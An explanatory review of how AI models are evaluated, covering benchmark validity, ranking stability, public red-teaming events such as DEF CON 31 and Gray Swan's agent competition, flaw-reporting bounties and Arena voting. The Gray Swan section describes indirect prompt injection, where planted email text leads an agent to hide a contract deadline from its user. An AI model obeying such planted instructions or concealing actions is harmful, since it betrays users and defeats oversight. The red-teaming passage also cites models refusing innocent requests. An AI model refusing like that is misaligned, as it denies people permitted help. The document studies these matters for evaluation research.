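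They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths, and that problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far when it concludes from the same review that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Without such evidence, readers don't know whether a benchmark is valid, and some of these benchmarks may be perfectly good. It would also be a mistake to assume that a benchmark is valid because its article offered evidence, since in some of those articles the authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

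The review covers conference papers, so it includes little about tests from outside academia. It omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it would miss most of the tests that people build on sites like Kaggle.

### Putting a number on validity

Convergent and discriminant validity are claims about correlations, so researchers with enough scores can check them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the two ideas to 56 benchmarks. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), uses results for 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard.

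That benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, comes from the community-built BIG-bench, which consists of 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. It contains 23 of those tasks, chosen because no model had beaten the average human rater on them. So this study of measurement uses data from a test whose tasks, though not its individual items, were selected for difficulty.

Kearns starts from a standard model in psychology:

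$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one language model's scores, $f$ is a shorter list of its underlying capabilities, $L$ shows how strongly each score depends on each capability, and $e$ is the error specific to each test. If two maths tests measure mathematical ability, both should have large entries in $L$ for that capability (convergent validity), and a geography quiz should have a smaller one (discriminant validity).

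When Kearns fitted this statistical model with five capabilities, one of them explained 72% of the variation the scores shared. An earlier study of language models had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks the factor mostly reflects model size. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tend to do better on everything, so a factor that tracks size will look like a general ability.

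Kearns's alternative lets a model's size influence its capabilities. It also replaces the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, because multiple-choice scores can't rise above 100% and usually don't fall far below chance. With these changes, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variation. Kearns associates them roughly with simple counting and parsing, intuitions about meaning such as recognising sarcasm, and keeping track of several steps.

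Kearns credits the improvement to including size, but another result in the thesis casts doubt on this. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the curve. Including size did give better results on two measures that balance fit against complexity, but worse results on the ordinary measures of fit.

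As a further check, Kearns hid each of the 19 parts in turn, estimated the capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the best scores on the hidden part. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. But the difference between the first two was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events. The thesis shows how researchers could test claims about validity, but not that its model predicts better than the existing method.

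### Hardt's defence of rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt offers a different defence of benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt (2026) published a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, in October. That month, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summed up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

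In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems with the same title as the book, Hardt accepts nearly all the standard criticisms of benchmarks, including that researchers overfit to them and that good scores often don't carry over to the real world. Yet benchmarks drove a decade of progress in image recognition, and Hardt thinks this was because rankings of models are much more stable than their scores. A model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but a model that beats its rival on one set usually beats it on the other too. Researchers built a dataset of noisy web images called ImageNot, deliberately making it different from ImageNet, the standard benchmark. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

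If Hardt is right, adversarial filtering is especially damaging because it can disturb the ranking, the one result that benchmarks had delivered reliably. Hardt's group has also proved that progress on dynamic benchmarks like Dynabench can stall after a few rounds, according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The proof shows only that stalling is possible, but that still counts against Meta AI's claim that the process "cannot saturate".

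The group disagrees with Bowman and Dahl about annotation. It finds that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for benchmarking is to collect one label per item. Ten labels make a single item more trustworthy, but the same money would buy single labels for ten items, which are apparently more useful for ranking models. A wrong label still matters a great deal to anyone examining individual failures.

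Hardt argues that language models have made rankings less stable. One reason is that developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, and some models' training data includes more material resembling the test, so a weaker model may score higher. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. According to slides from Friday Talks (2025), this restores highly consistent rankings. However, it measures how good a model could become with preparation, while most people use models as released. Outsiders also can't give a model extra training unless its developer lets them.

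The other reason is that many leaderboards now combine several tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and the leaderboard averages their ranks. A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then someone adds a weaker model, C, which comes last on the three tasks A wins and between B and A on the other two. A's average becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt says that more varied sets of tasks are necessarily more sensitive to such irrelevant changes. This is awkward for community-built tests, because variety is one of the main reasons to invite outsiders.

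Hardt also argues that as models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers run out of ways to test them, and that no ranking method will solve this. Using models as judges helps only to a limited extent, because they favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a few human labels, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction improves the estimate no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

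According to Hardt, benchmarks can still rank models and so give developers something to compete over. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* similarly distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show the direction of improvement, and as a certificate, to certify the level a model has reached. Each use requires its own evidence. Hardt is defending benchmarks as compasses, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs a certificate.

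### Passing a valid test

People who look for failures mainly reply that a valid test is no help in deciding what to fix if every model passes it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best methods now reach about 99.87% on MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, which leaves about 13 errors in every 10,000 images. Even if MNIST is a good sample of handwriting, a developer can learn very little from 13 errors, some of which may be illegible digits. Bean and colleagues themselves advise analysing errors, but this depends on having enough errors to analyse.

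This argument is right about development. Passing a valid test does give a developer a reason to stop working on that task, but a deliberate search for the remaining weaknesses takes much less work than testing a larger random sample. But the argument doesn't justify using the failures as a benchmark. A developer with 500 confirmed failures still doesn't know which ones users meet every day and which ones they will never meet, so even deciding what to fix first is partly guesswork.

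Bowman suggests using attacks to discover what deserves testing. If contributors find that a model mishandles negation, the organisers can collect a representative sample of sentences containing negation, including ones the model gets right, and measure how often it fails. This approach requires both a search and a careful sample, and the test will still miss any weakness that the contributors didn't find.

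## The case for treating public evaluation as security testing

A bank that learns of a security flaw in its website fixes it without first working out how many customers would have come across it, because thieves will look for flaws and need only one. On the security view, public evaluation should work the same way, with outsiders searching a language model for faults and its developer repairing them before anyone can exploit them. A representative sample of everyday requests can measure how well the model serves its users, but it will probably miss what a determined attacker could make the model do.

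### Four kinds of security test

A red team acts as an adversary. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). AI companies use it more loosely, for almost any organised attempt to make a model misbehave.

In penetration testing, the owner of a computer system hires experts to break into it. The two sides agree beforehand on what the experts may attack, and the experts report how they got in.

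In a bug bounty, the owner of a system invites strangers to look for faults in it. The owner publishes rules, pays for each genuine fault reported, and usually asks the finder to keep quiet until it is fixed. OpenAI opened a bounty in April 2023 that paid set amounts per vulnerability, as Pringle (2023) reported in *Fortune*.

Fuzzing replaces the human attacker with a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. Khandelwal's automatic rewriting of prompts tests language models in a similar way. Much of the difficulty in applying security methods to models comes from having to judge whether an answer is bad, whereas a crash is unmistakable.

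### Why many searchers find what builders miss

Suppose that a model has a fault which any one tester has a 0.1% chance of finding. If $N$ testers search independently, and each finds the fault with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

This is about 2% with 20 testers and about 89% with 2,244, the number who took part in a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

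The formula depends on the testers searching independently. A developer's own staff have often had similar training and share assumptions about how people will use the product, so doubling their number may uncover little new. Strangers differ more from one another. At DEF CON in 2022, a visitor repeating a demonstration of bias in an image generator typed "good nurses" and got a picture unfit for children. *Generative Red Team Recap*, by AI Village, the group that runs the conference's machine-learning events, describes the incident as typical of the biggest risk from generative AI, that a model does something harmful when nobody asked it to.

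People without the right background will also miss some faults. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a challenge in Singapore in which participants looked for bias across nine countries and languages, and a pilot in late 2024 that NIST opened to all US residents. Few companies could assemble a comparable team from their own staff.

Another argument concerns incentives, since a company that tests its model privately decides both what to check and whether the model has passed. The organisers of the 2023 event gave this as a reason for holding it, in a summary that appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

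Attackers also change their methods, so a fixed collection of old attacks soon becomes a poor test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points to defences that had stopped every attack in earlier tests but failed easily against attackers who adapted. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, similarly argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that testing a defence against people who are actively trying to win gives a better idea of how it will hold up.

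Together these are strong reasons to let outsiders search for faults. They don't establish that the number of faults outsiders find is a good measure of a model, and the two largest bodies of public evidence differ a good deal in how strong a conclusion they can support on that question.

### DEF CON 31

The 2023 event, the Generative Red Team Challenge, nearly didn't happen. Several developers had been interested, but AI Village recalls that they backed away after ChatGPT came out and people began posting its failures online. Their lawyers thought a room full of hackers would produce more of the same. The organisers had given up by the end of January 2023, then revived the plan after a trial with community-college students in March and support from the White House. The final agreement added that contestants would not know which model they were attacking, and that disclosure would follow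 six months later, through a process like the one for software vulnerabilities.

Eight developers supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Over two and a half days, contestants chose from 21 challenges, each worth points. They had to make the model reveal a hidden credit card number in one challenge, get some mathematics wrong in another and invent a US law in a third. Contestants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded.

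The organisers had worried about grading. At a rehearsal at Howard University, they needed about one grader for every five players. They found that one person could sort the submissions, but final grades needed more than one person. The organiser who wrote AI Village's account lacked the cultural background to grade several of the submissions.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the totals:

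| Measure | Total |
|---|---:|
| Participants | 2,244 |
| Messages | 164,208 |
| Conversations | 17,469 |
| Submissions | 6,384 |
| Accepted submissions | 2,702 |

The slides give the share of accepted submissions as 45.39%, but 2,702 accepted out of 6,384 submissions is 42.3%. The higher figure may be an average across challenges. ITPro Today reports 2,702 as the number of submissions, not the number accepted. Accepted submissions make up 15.5% of all conversations, though contestants may have started many conversations just to look around.

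Success rates varied widely by challenge. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty mathematics and 61% for invented geography, but only 20% for getting a model to excuse human rights violations. Contestants' effort was also uneven, with 2,350 conversations about the credit card and 191 about "overcorrection", which meant showing that a model treated majority and minority groups inconsistently. When people choose their own targets, some areas get less testing, so the 89% in the earlier calculation is too optimistic for faults in those areas.

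The organisers called their report "a preliminary exploration" and acknowledged the limits of the data. The published conversations did not identify each model's developer, so nobody could use them to rank the eight. The systems also weren't equivalent, because some developers had provided research models with little safety training, while others had provided complete services with extra layers of protection.

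They also found that the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. People talk to chatbots conversationally and mention their own opinions, and a model may give an agreeable but false response. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs. This finding is important but fits awkwardly with the security view, because people can trigger the fault by accident, without an attacker.

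### A competition with a stated attacker

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a much more tightly designed competition in late 2025. It targeted agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or editing files, and focused on indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's.

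In Dziemian and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls one piece of outside content, such as an email or a web page, and wants one particular harmful action. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Most scenarios used two automated judges, one that compared the agent's actions with the forbidden one and another that scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment.

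The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 464 participants, 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes against 13 models. Every model failed at least once. The overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%. Including unsubmitted attempts is an improvement on DEF CON, where the headline percentage left out attempts that contestants abandoned.

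The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and Claude in 13. Most models had faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the success rates stayed fairly steady throughout. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking reflects the models rather than how much effort participants put into attacking each one.

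That seems right for the large gaps. It is less convincing for models close together, because participants moved freely between models and scenarios. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning for most models but not all, so the test conditions differed. Gemini's last place was due in large part to one kind of task, controlling a computer through its screen, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time.

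The 8,648 successes also don't represent 8,648 separate faults, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and an attack with one word changed counted again. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A security team would probably record those as a single weakness. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, which suggests that opening a search to everyone has another benefit, since the organisers don't need to know in advance who the best attackers are.

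Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attack, since a real attacker would rarely see the whole conversation beforehand. Seeing it does make attacks easier, but the rates average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' first guesses, so an expert working under the same conditions would presumably exceed them.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). New rounds keep the attacks current, but each one brings new scenarios and newer models, and either could cause a change in the success rate between rounds.

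### Point by point

A drive to collect questions resembles both of these events. Its organizers also invite strangers, reward them for a model's failures and hope they will think of something the builders didn't. The table compares such a drive with ordinary security testing and public attack competitions.

| | Penetration test or bug bounty | Public attack competition | Question-writing drive |
|---|---|---|---|
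| Aim | Find faults so that the owner can repair them | Find faults and compare models | Build a test that models find hard |
| Threat model | A stated attacker with stated means | Precise in Gray Swan's competition, loose at DEF CON | Usually none |
| Success | The tester does something the system should prevent | Judges confirm that the model did what the challenge forbids | The model's answer differs from the reference answer |
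| Attempts counted | Seldom | Yes, though not always in the headline rate | Sometimes, as on Dynabench; many projects keep only the accepted items |
| After a finding | Private report, repair, retest | Developers get data; repair is up to them | The item joins the test; nobody has to repair anything |
| Secrecy | The public waits until the owner has made a repair | Organisers withhold most working attacks from the public | Organisers may withhold items from developers |
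| Ranking | No | Often | Usually the main purpose |

Security testing and public evaluation differ most basically in what counts as success. A tester who reads another customer's account has broken a rule that everybody accepts, whereas a model that gets a sum wrong has made a mistake without giving anyone unauthorised access. DEF CON's organisers put both kinds of failure on the same challenge board, and the easiest challenge by far was the one with no security content. A wrong answer can still do serious harm, for instance when someone asks about a medicine, but judging how serious requires knowing who asks such questions and how often, which security testers usually don't consider.

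A security tester tells the developer about a fault before telling the public, so that the developer can repair it before attackers learn of it. Benchmark organisers, by contrast, often withhold material from developers. Google DeepMind's researchers, for example, kept most of Humanity's First Exam private. A penetration tester who withheld most findings from the developer would prevent the repairs that the testing is meant to enable.

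Both kinds of secrecy make sense, but they can't both apply to the same item. A question is no longer a fair test of a developer's next model once an organiser reports it to that developer as a fault. An organiser could report half the items and keep the other half for measurement. Gray Swan's organisers chose to collect new attacks every round. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave the full data to the British and American government institutes, and published 95 attacks that had worked on one open-weight model but on none of the closed ones.

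Repairs are also harder to verify in a model than in ordinary software. A programmer can often point to the faulty line and show that it is gone. Developers usually repair a model by training it further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere and may fix only the examples in the report. Retests can also mislead. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many of them failed the second time. If an attack works half the time, a developer who tries it once after retraining has a 50% chance of seeing it fail even if the training changed nothing. The chance that five tries all fail is about 3%, so a retest has to repeat the attack several times.

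Rankings fit the security view worst. The number of faults reported depends on how many people looked, how skilled they were and what the owner paid. A company with a generous bounty will receive more reports than a competitor with none, but that doesn't show its software is worse. Attack competitions can support a rough comparison when they give similar crowds access to every model and count all attempts. Most question-writing drives do neither, and a drive that filters its questions against particular models also puts those models at a disadvantage.

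A question-writing drive searches for faults, as security testing does, but lacks most of the steps before and after the search. An organiser could add some of them with fairly little effort, by stating who is likely to ask such questions, recording failed attempts and sending some of the findings to developers. The drive would still produce a list of faults rather than a measure of ability.

### The charge of security theatre

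Security theatre refers to measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues apply the term to how companies and governments were using red-teaming by early 2024. They examined six published exercises, including one at DEF CON and others on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and surveyed 104 research papers.

They found little agreement on what red-teaming was. Some exercises had a definite target, such as risks to national security, while others just told people to look for "harmful" behaviour. Paid crowds and visitors to live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to return to whatever was easy to break. Two exercises with expert teams ran for six or seven months. Organisers published examples of their findings in only three of the six cases.

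All six exercises exposed problems, and none led the developer to hold back its model. Those releases may have been reasonable, because a developer can repair a fault and then release. The more serious criticism is that developers seldom described their repairs in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. Feffer and colleagues also argued that a company's own team has reasons not to recommend stopping a release, while an outside team may recommend it but have no power to enforce it.

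They also object to the balance of harms that researchers study. Of the 104 papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that everyone would reject, such as leaking private information. They think efforts to prevent disputed harms have produced models that refuse innocent requests, in one case for information about buying a can of Coke. But a count of papers is weak evidence that the effort is misplaced, and people can suffer from hate speech even if they disagree about where it begins.

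Their conclusion is milder than the phrase in their title. They say that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", but they accept that companies may do useful work in private. They report that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, about the threat model, the team's resources, who will see the findings and who is responsible for repairs. Gray Swan's competition addresses many of these, though it leaves repairs to the developers.

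In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about the field and responds by describing its own practice. The team starts from a framework of threat models and imitates real attacks on complete products, since a product may have weaknesses that tests of the model alone would not expose. This answers the complaint about vague aims, at least for Microsoft, but it doesn't help much with public events, where contestants usually get only a chat window and an hour.

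*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) partly supports the critics. It describes red-teaming as critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits its problem, and argues that the AI version has narrowed to finding technical flaws in models. If that is correct, having more people look for flaws won't address whether the solution suits the problem. A crowd attacking a medical chatbot can show that it gives bad advice, but not whether the hospital has a nurse check the advice before patients see it.

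Other defenders value public events for more than the faults they uncover. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) proposes organising public participation so that people learn how these systems fail and communities' own concerns get attention. These educational and political aims may be good reasons to hold an event, but an event could achieve both without finding anything that a developer didn't already know.

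### Reporting a flaw

Someone who finds a security flaw in ordinary software can usually find out whom to tell and what will happen next. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that flaw reporting in AI lags far behind, and makes three proposals. Researchers should report flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules. Developers should run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legally protect researchers who act in good faith. The industry should build shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone the flaw affects.

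The public competitions provide some support for each proposal. At DEF CON in 2023, the organisers had to arrange special access to the models because developers might otherwise have banned accounts that repeatedly raised forbidden topics. A researcher working alone has nobody to arrange such access. The case for shared infrastructure is even stronger. Dziemian and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Anyone who reported those attacks only to Anthropic would have left eight other developers exposed.

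AI Village tested something close to a standard report in 2024. *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* says that single examples of bad behaviour "can tell you where to look" but don't amount to a proper evaluation. The organisers asked contestants to write reports using Inspect, a software framework for testing models. The developer would accept or reject each report, and independent experts would help settle disputes. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, found the event "less flashy and more procedural" than the one the year before.

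*To Err is AI* (2024) describes a contest to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The organisers began by telling a packed room of hackers that they would fail. A panel from OLMo's safety programme then paid contestants who showed that the documentation needed to disclose more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. This neatly settles what counts as a flaw, because the documentation provides a standard for judging the model. However, a developer can resolve a report by disclosing the weakness in the documentation, without changing how the model behaves.

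Developers now offer outside testers more than they did in 2023, although they mostly set the terms themselves. OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security bounty. SecurityWeek reported that it covers prompt injection by third parties, theft of data and harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, and that staff may move reports between the two programmes. OpenAI excludes most jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules) if they lead only to rude language or to information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may reward other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to users being harmed and a discrete step would fix them.

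That condition excludes most of what a question-writing drive finds. Miscounting the letters in a word, for example, is a real weakness in a model, but it does not lead directly to harm and has no single fix. OpenAI's rules therefore exclude roughly the same weaknesses for which the comparison between public evaluation and security testing fails. The rules are also narrower than the programmes Longpre and colleagues proposed, because OpenAI decides which harms qualify.

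Public testing is more restricted for the most dangerous subjects. Infosecurity Magazine notes that OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, including biological ones. Its biological bounty accepts testers by application, and in 2026 OpenAI doubled the top reward, for a universal jailbreak, to $50,000. After testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July 2026, only GPT-5.6 remained in scope. Selecting applicants is sensible when a successful finding could help someone make a weapon, but it loses part of the advantage of a large and varied crowd.

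Public security testing of language models is growing. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a public challenge with $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the sum it had offered in the 2025 competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November, describes a three-week public bounty on prompt injection that Reflection, the model's developer, is sponsoring with other leading laboratories. Contestants attack the kind of agent software that customers use, which should partly answer the objection that public events test models in isolation. Sponsorship by the companies being tested weakens the argument that public evaluation is independent, although the company being tested also pays for most ordinary penetration tests.

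AI Village has also applied the method to evaluations themselves. Its *Generative Red Team 3* promises bounties to people who show that a test of a model is incomplete or contains errors. The security approach suits many of these faults better than it suits a chatbot's wrong answers. If a reference answer is wrong, someone can report it, the organisers can correct it, and anyone with access to the item can check the correction.

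## The case for letting users and communities judge

Anyone who doubts the reference answer to a physics problem can redo the calculation, but many requests to language models have no answer to check against. If a tenant wants a firm but friendly letter to a landlord, the tenant is the best judge of whether the letter is good enough.

Supporters of user judgement apply this well beyond letters. Somebody has to choose a test's questions and decide what counts as success, and both choices affect which model scores higher. Suppose model A handles 90% of programming requests well and 60% of letters, while model B handles 70% and 80%. If four-fifths of the test is programming, A wins by 84% to 72%. If four-fifths is letters, B wins by 78% to 66%. Neither mix is right for everyone. A laboratory full of programmers will probably find the first one natural, and people who mostly write letters will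 then pick the wrong model if they rely on its test. Supporters conclude that the people who use a model should choose both the questions and the standard of success.

Careful organisers who treat a test as a measuring instrument could find out what people ask and sample it fairly. That would settle the mix of questions, at least for one group of users, but not what makes a letter good. It would also leave out the user's effect on the result. In the British medical study, for example, the models did far better alone than people did with their help.

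The argument is also political. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) object in *MonitrLLM* that projects collecting people's conversations with models give those people little influence over what researchers ask, what counts as success and who hears the findings.

These arguments are most convincing on matters the user knows best. The tenant knows what the letter was for, but may not know whether it is correct about tenancy law.

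### From a vote to a rating

The best-known attempt to rank models by users' judgements is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any request, and the site shows replies from two models side by side, without naming the models until the visitor has voted. The visitor can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The visitor then votes for the left reply, the right reply, a tie, or both being bad. The organisers filter out conversations that mention a model or its developer, since the voter may have worked out which model was which.

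Chatbot Arena has users compare models' answers because a crowd of strangers would never apply one marking scheme consistently. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

Ranking models by their share of wins would reward those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength $\xi$ and assumes that

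$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\xi_B-\xi_A}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. On the usual 400-point scale, which chess players also use, the same relation between two ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

If A leads B by 100 points, $10^{-100/400}$ is about 0.56, and A should win $1/1.56$, or 64%, of the votes. With a 10-point lead, A should win only 51.4%, so users may find it almost impossible to tell apart neighbouring models near the top of the leaderboard. The method can also compare models that voters have never compared directly. If B leads C by 100 points, A leads C by 200 and should beat it 76% of the time.

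Giving each model a single strength can hide disagreements between groups of users, which matters a good deal if communities are meant to judge models for themselves. Suppose programmers prefer A to B in 80% of votes, letter writers prefer B to A in 80%, and the two groups vote equally often. The models tie, so the ranking doesn't show either group which model suits it much better. Arena (2026) now lists separate leaderboards for text, web development, search and other work, which helps when the disagreement follows the type of task, but not when two groups want different things from the same task.

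### What voters notice and what they miss

Arena's voters are self-selected and were not sampled to represent any wider group. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try new models, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. The site has grown enormously since, but growth alone does not make its voters representative.

One response is to collect votes where people work. Copilot Arena puts the comparison inside programmers' own editing software, so voters are choosing code for a real task. SciArena collects votes on scientific questions that require a long answer based on published research. *DSArena* (2026) extends the method to data science, where models process the data, build a statistical model and write a complete report. It also asks voters for their reasons. These projects make the voters more relevant to the task, but they may also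 make voting well harder, since checking a whole report takes much longer than comparing two paragraphs.

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley recheck a random sample of votes to find out how well ordinary voters judge. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair of answers, looking up facts. Voters agreed with them between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time. The students agreed with each other 79.4% of the time on one pair of models and 89.8% on the other. Some of the disagreement was a matter of taste, but the researchers attributed most of the rest to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

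That gap is larger than it looks. Against the much weaker Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo won 81.2% of users' votes but 89.4% and 86.9% of the two students' votes. On the 400-point scale, its lead is about 250 points by the users' votes and roughly 330 to 370 by the students'. The users still ranked the better model first, but errors of this size could easily reverse the order of two close models if the less accurate one writes more attractively.

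Some people also vote without reading. The researchers tried a statistical check on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. Random votes mostly pull models' ratings closer together and don't favour a particular model, so they are probably a smaller problem than honest votes for answers that are confident but wrong.

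The complaint that voters reward style became hard to dismiss in April 2025. Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena that differed from the public release. Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the public version and changed its rules.

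Surge AI, a rival vendor, says the customised model answered a question about the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. It also says it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined. This is a much higher rate of disagreement than Chiang and colleagues found, and Surge AI has a commercial reason to report it. Still, the two results don't flatly contradict each other, because models had improved a lot in the meantime and their remaining errors may be harder to spot.

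Supporters of user judgement can fairly argue that layout and tone are part of what people want, and that an expert who ignores them is measuring something else. But Arena's voters choose between two replies before they have used either one, for example by sending a letter or handing in an essay, so they are mostly judging how useful an answer looks.

### Standards that rise

Users' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions that a developer promises not to alter, so the models themselves were unlikely to be the cause of any drop in voters' satisfaction.

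In the study's account, a voter chooses "both are bad" when even the better reply falls below the voter's minimum standard. The average share of these votes was 17.1%, and for the same pair of models the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model showed no trend in 2024, so people were rejecting more answers but still preferred the same ones.

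The researchers considered whether the voters had changed or only their questions. The rise remained after they controlled for language, difficulty and type of request, but the data contained no prompt text, so the controls may have missed some change in the questions. The rise also appeared within individual voters, at 1.90 points a month, although voters were identified by network address, so an office or household may count as one person. People who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived in 2023, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere.

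Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved a great deal. A developer who tracked only satisfaction could conclude that they hadn't improved. Users are entitled to expect more over time, but this means their verdicts of "good enough" from different years can't be compared, while rankings hold up fairly well. These votes, which are a very different source from ImageNet, therefore give some support to Moritz Hardt's argument that rankings are more stable than scores.

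### The Leaderboard Illusion

A site that lets users judge can still favor some companies in how it runs the contest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Arena battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they began the study when they noticed their own model appeared less often than proprietary ones.

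Their main complaint was that a provider could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each one scored, and release only the best. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because ratings contain some luck. If the luck in one rating has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the best of $N$ identical versions will on average exceed their true rating by

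$$\text{gain} \approx c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_{10}\approx 1.5,\quad c_{27}\approx 2.0$$

The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model that handles images. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10. A provider that submitted 27 identical copies could then expect its best score to be about 20 points higher by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though their margins of error overlapped slightly.

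The paper also reports a simulation, but states the result inconsistently. One passage gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives it as about 50 points for 20.

Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. It dismissed the simulated gain because the researchers had simply chosen how much the versions varied. Its own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it said that even this would disappear as new votes came in. It added that the two identical copies had scored within each other's margins of error.

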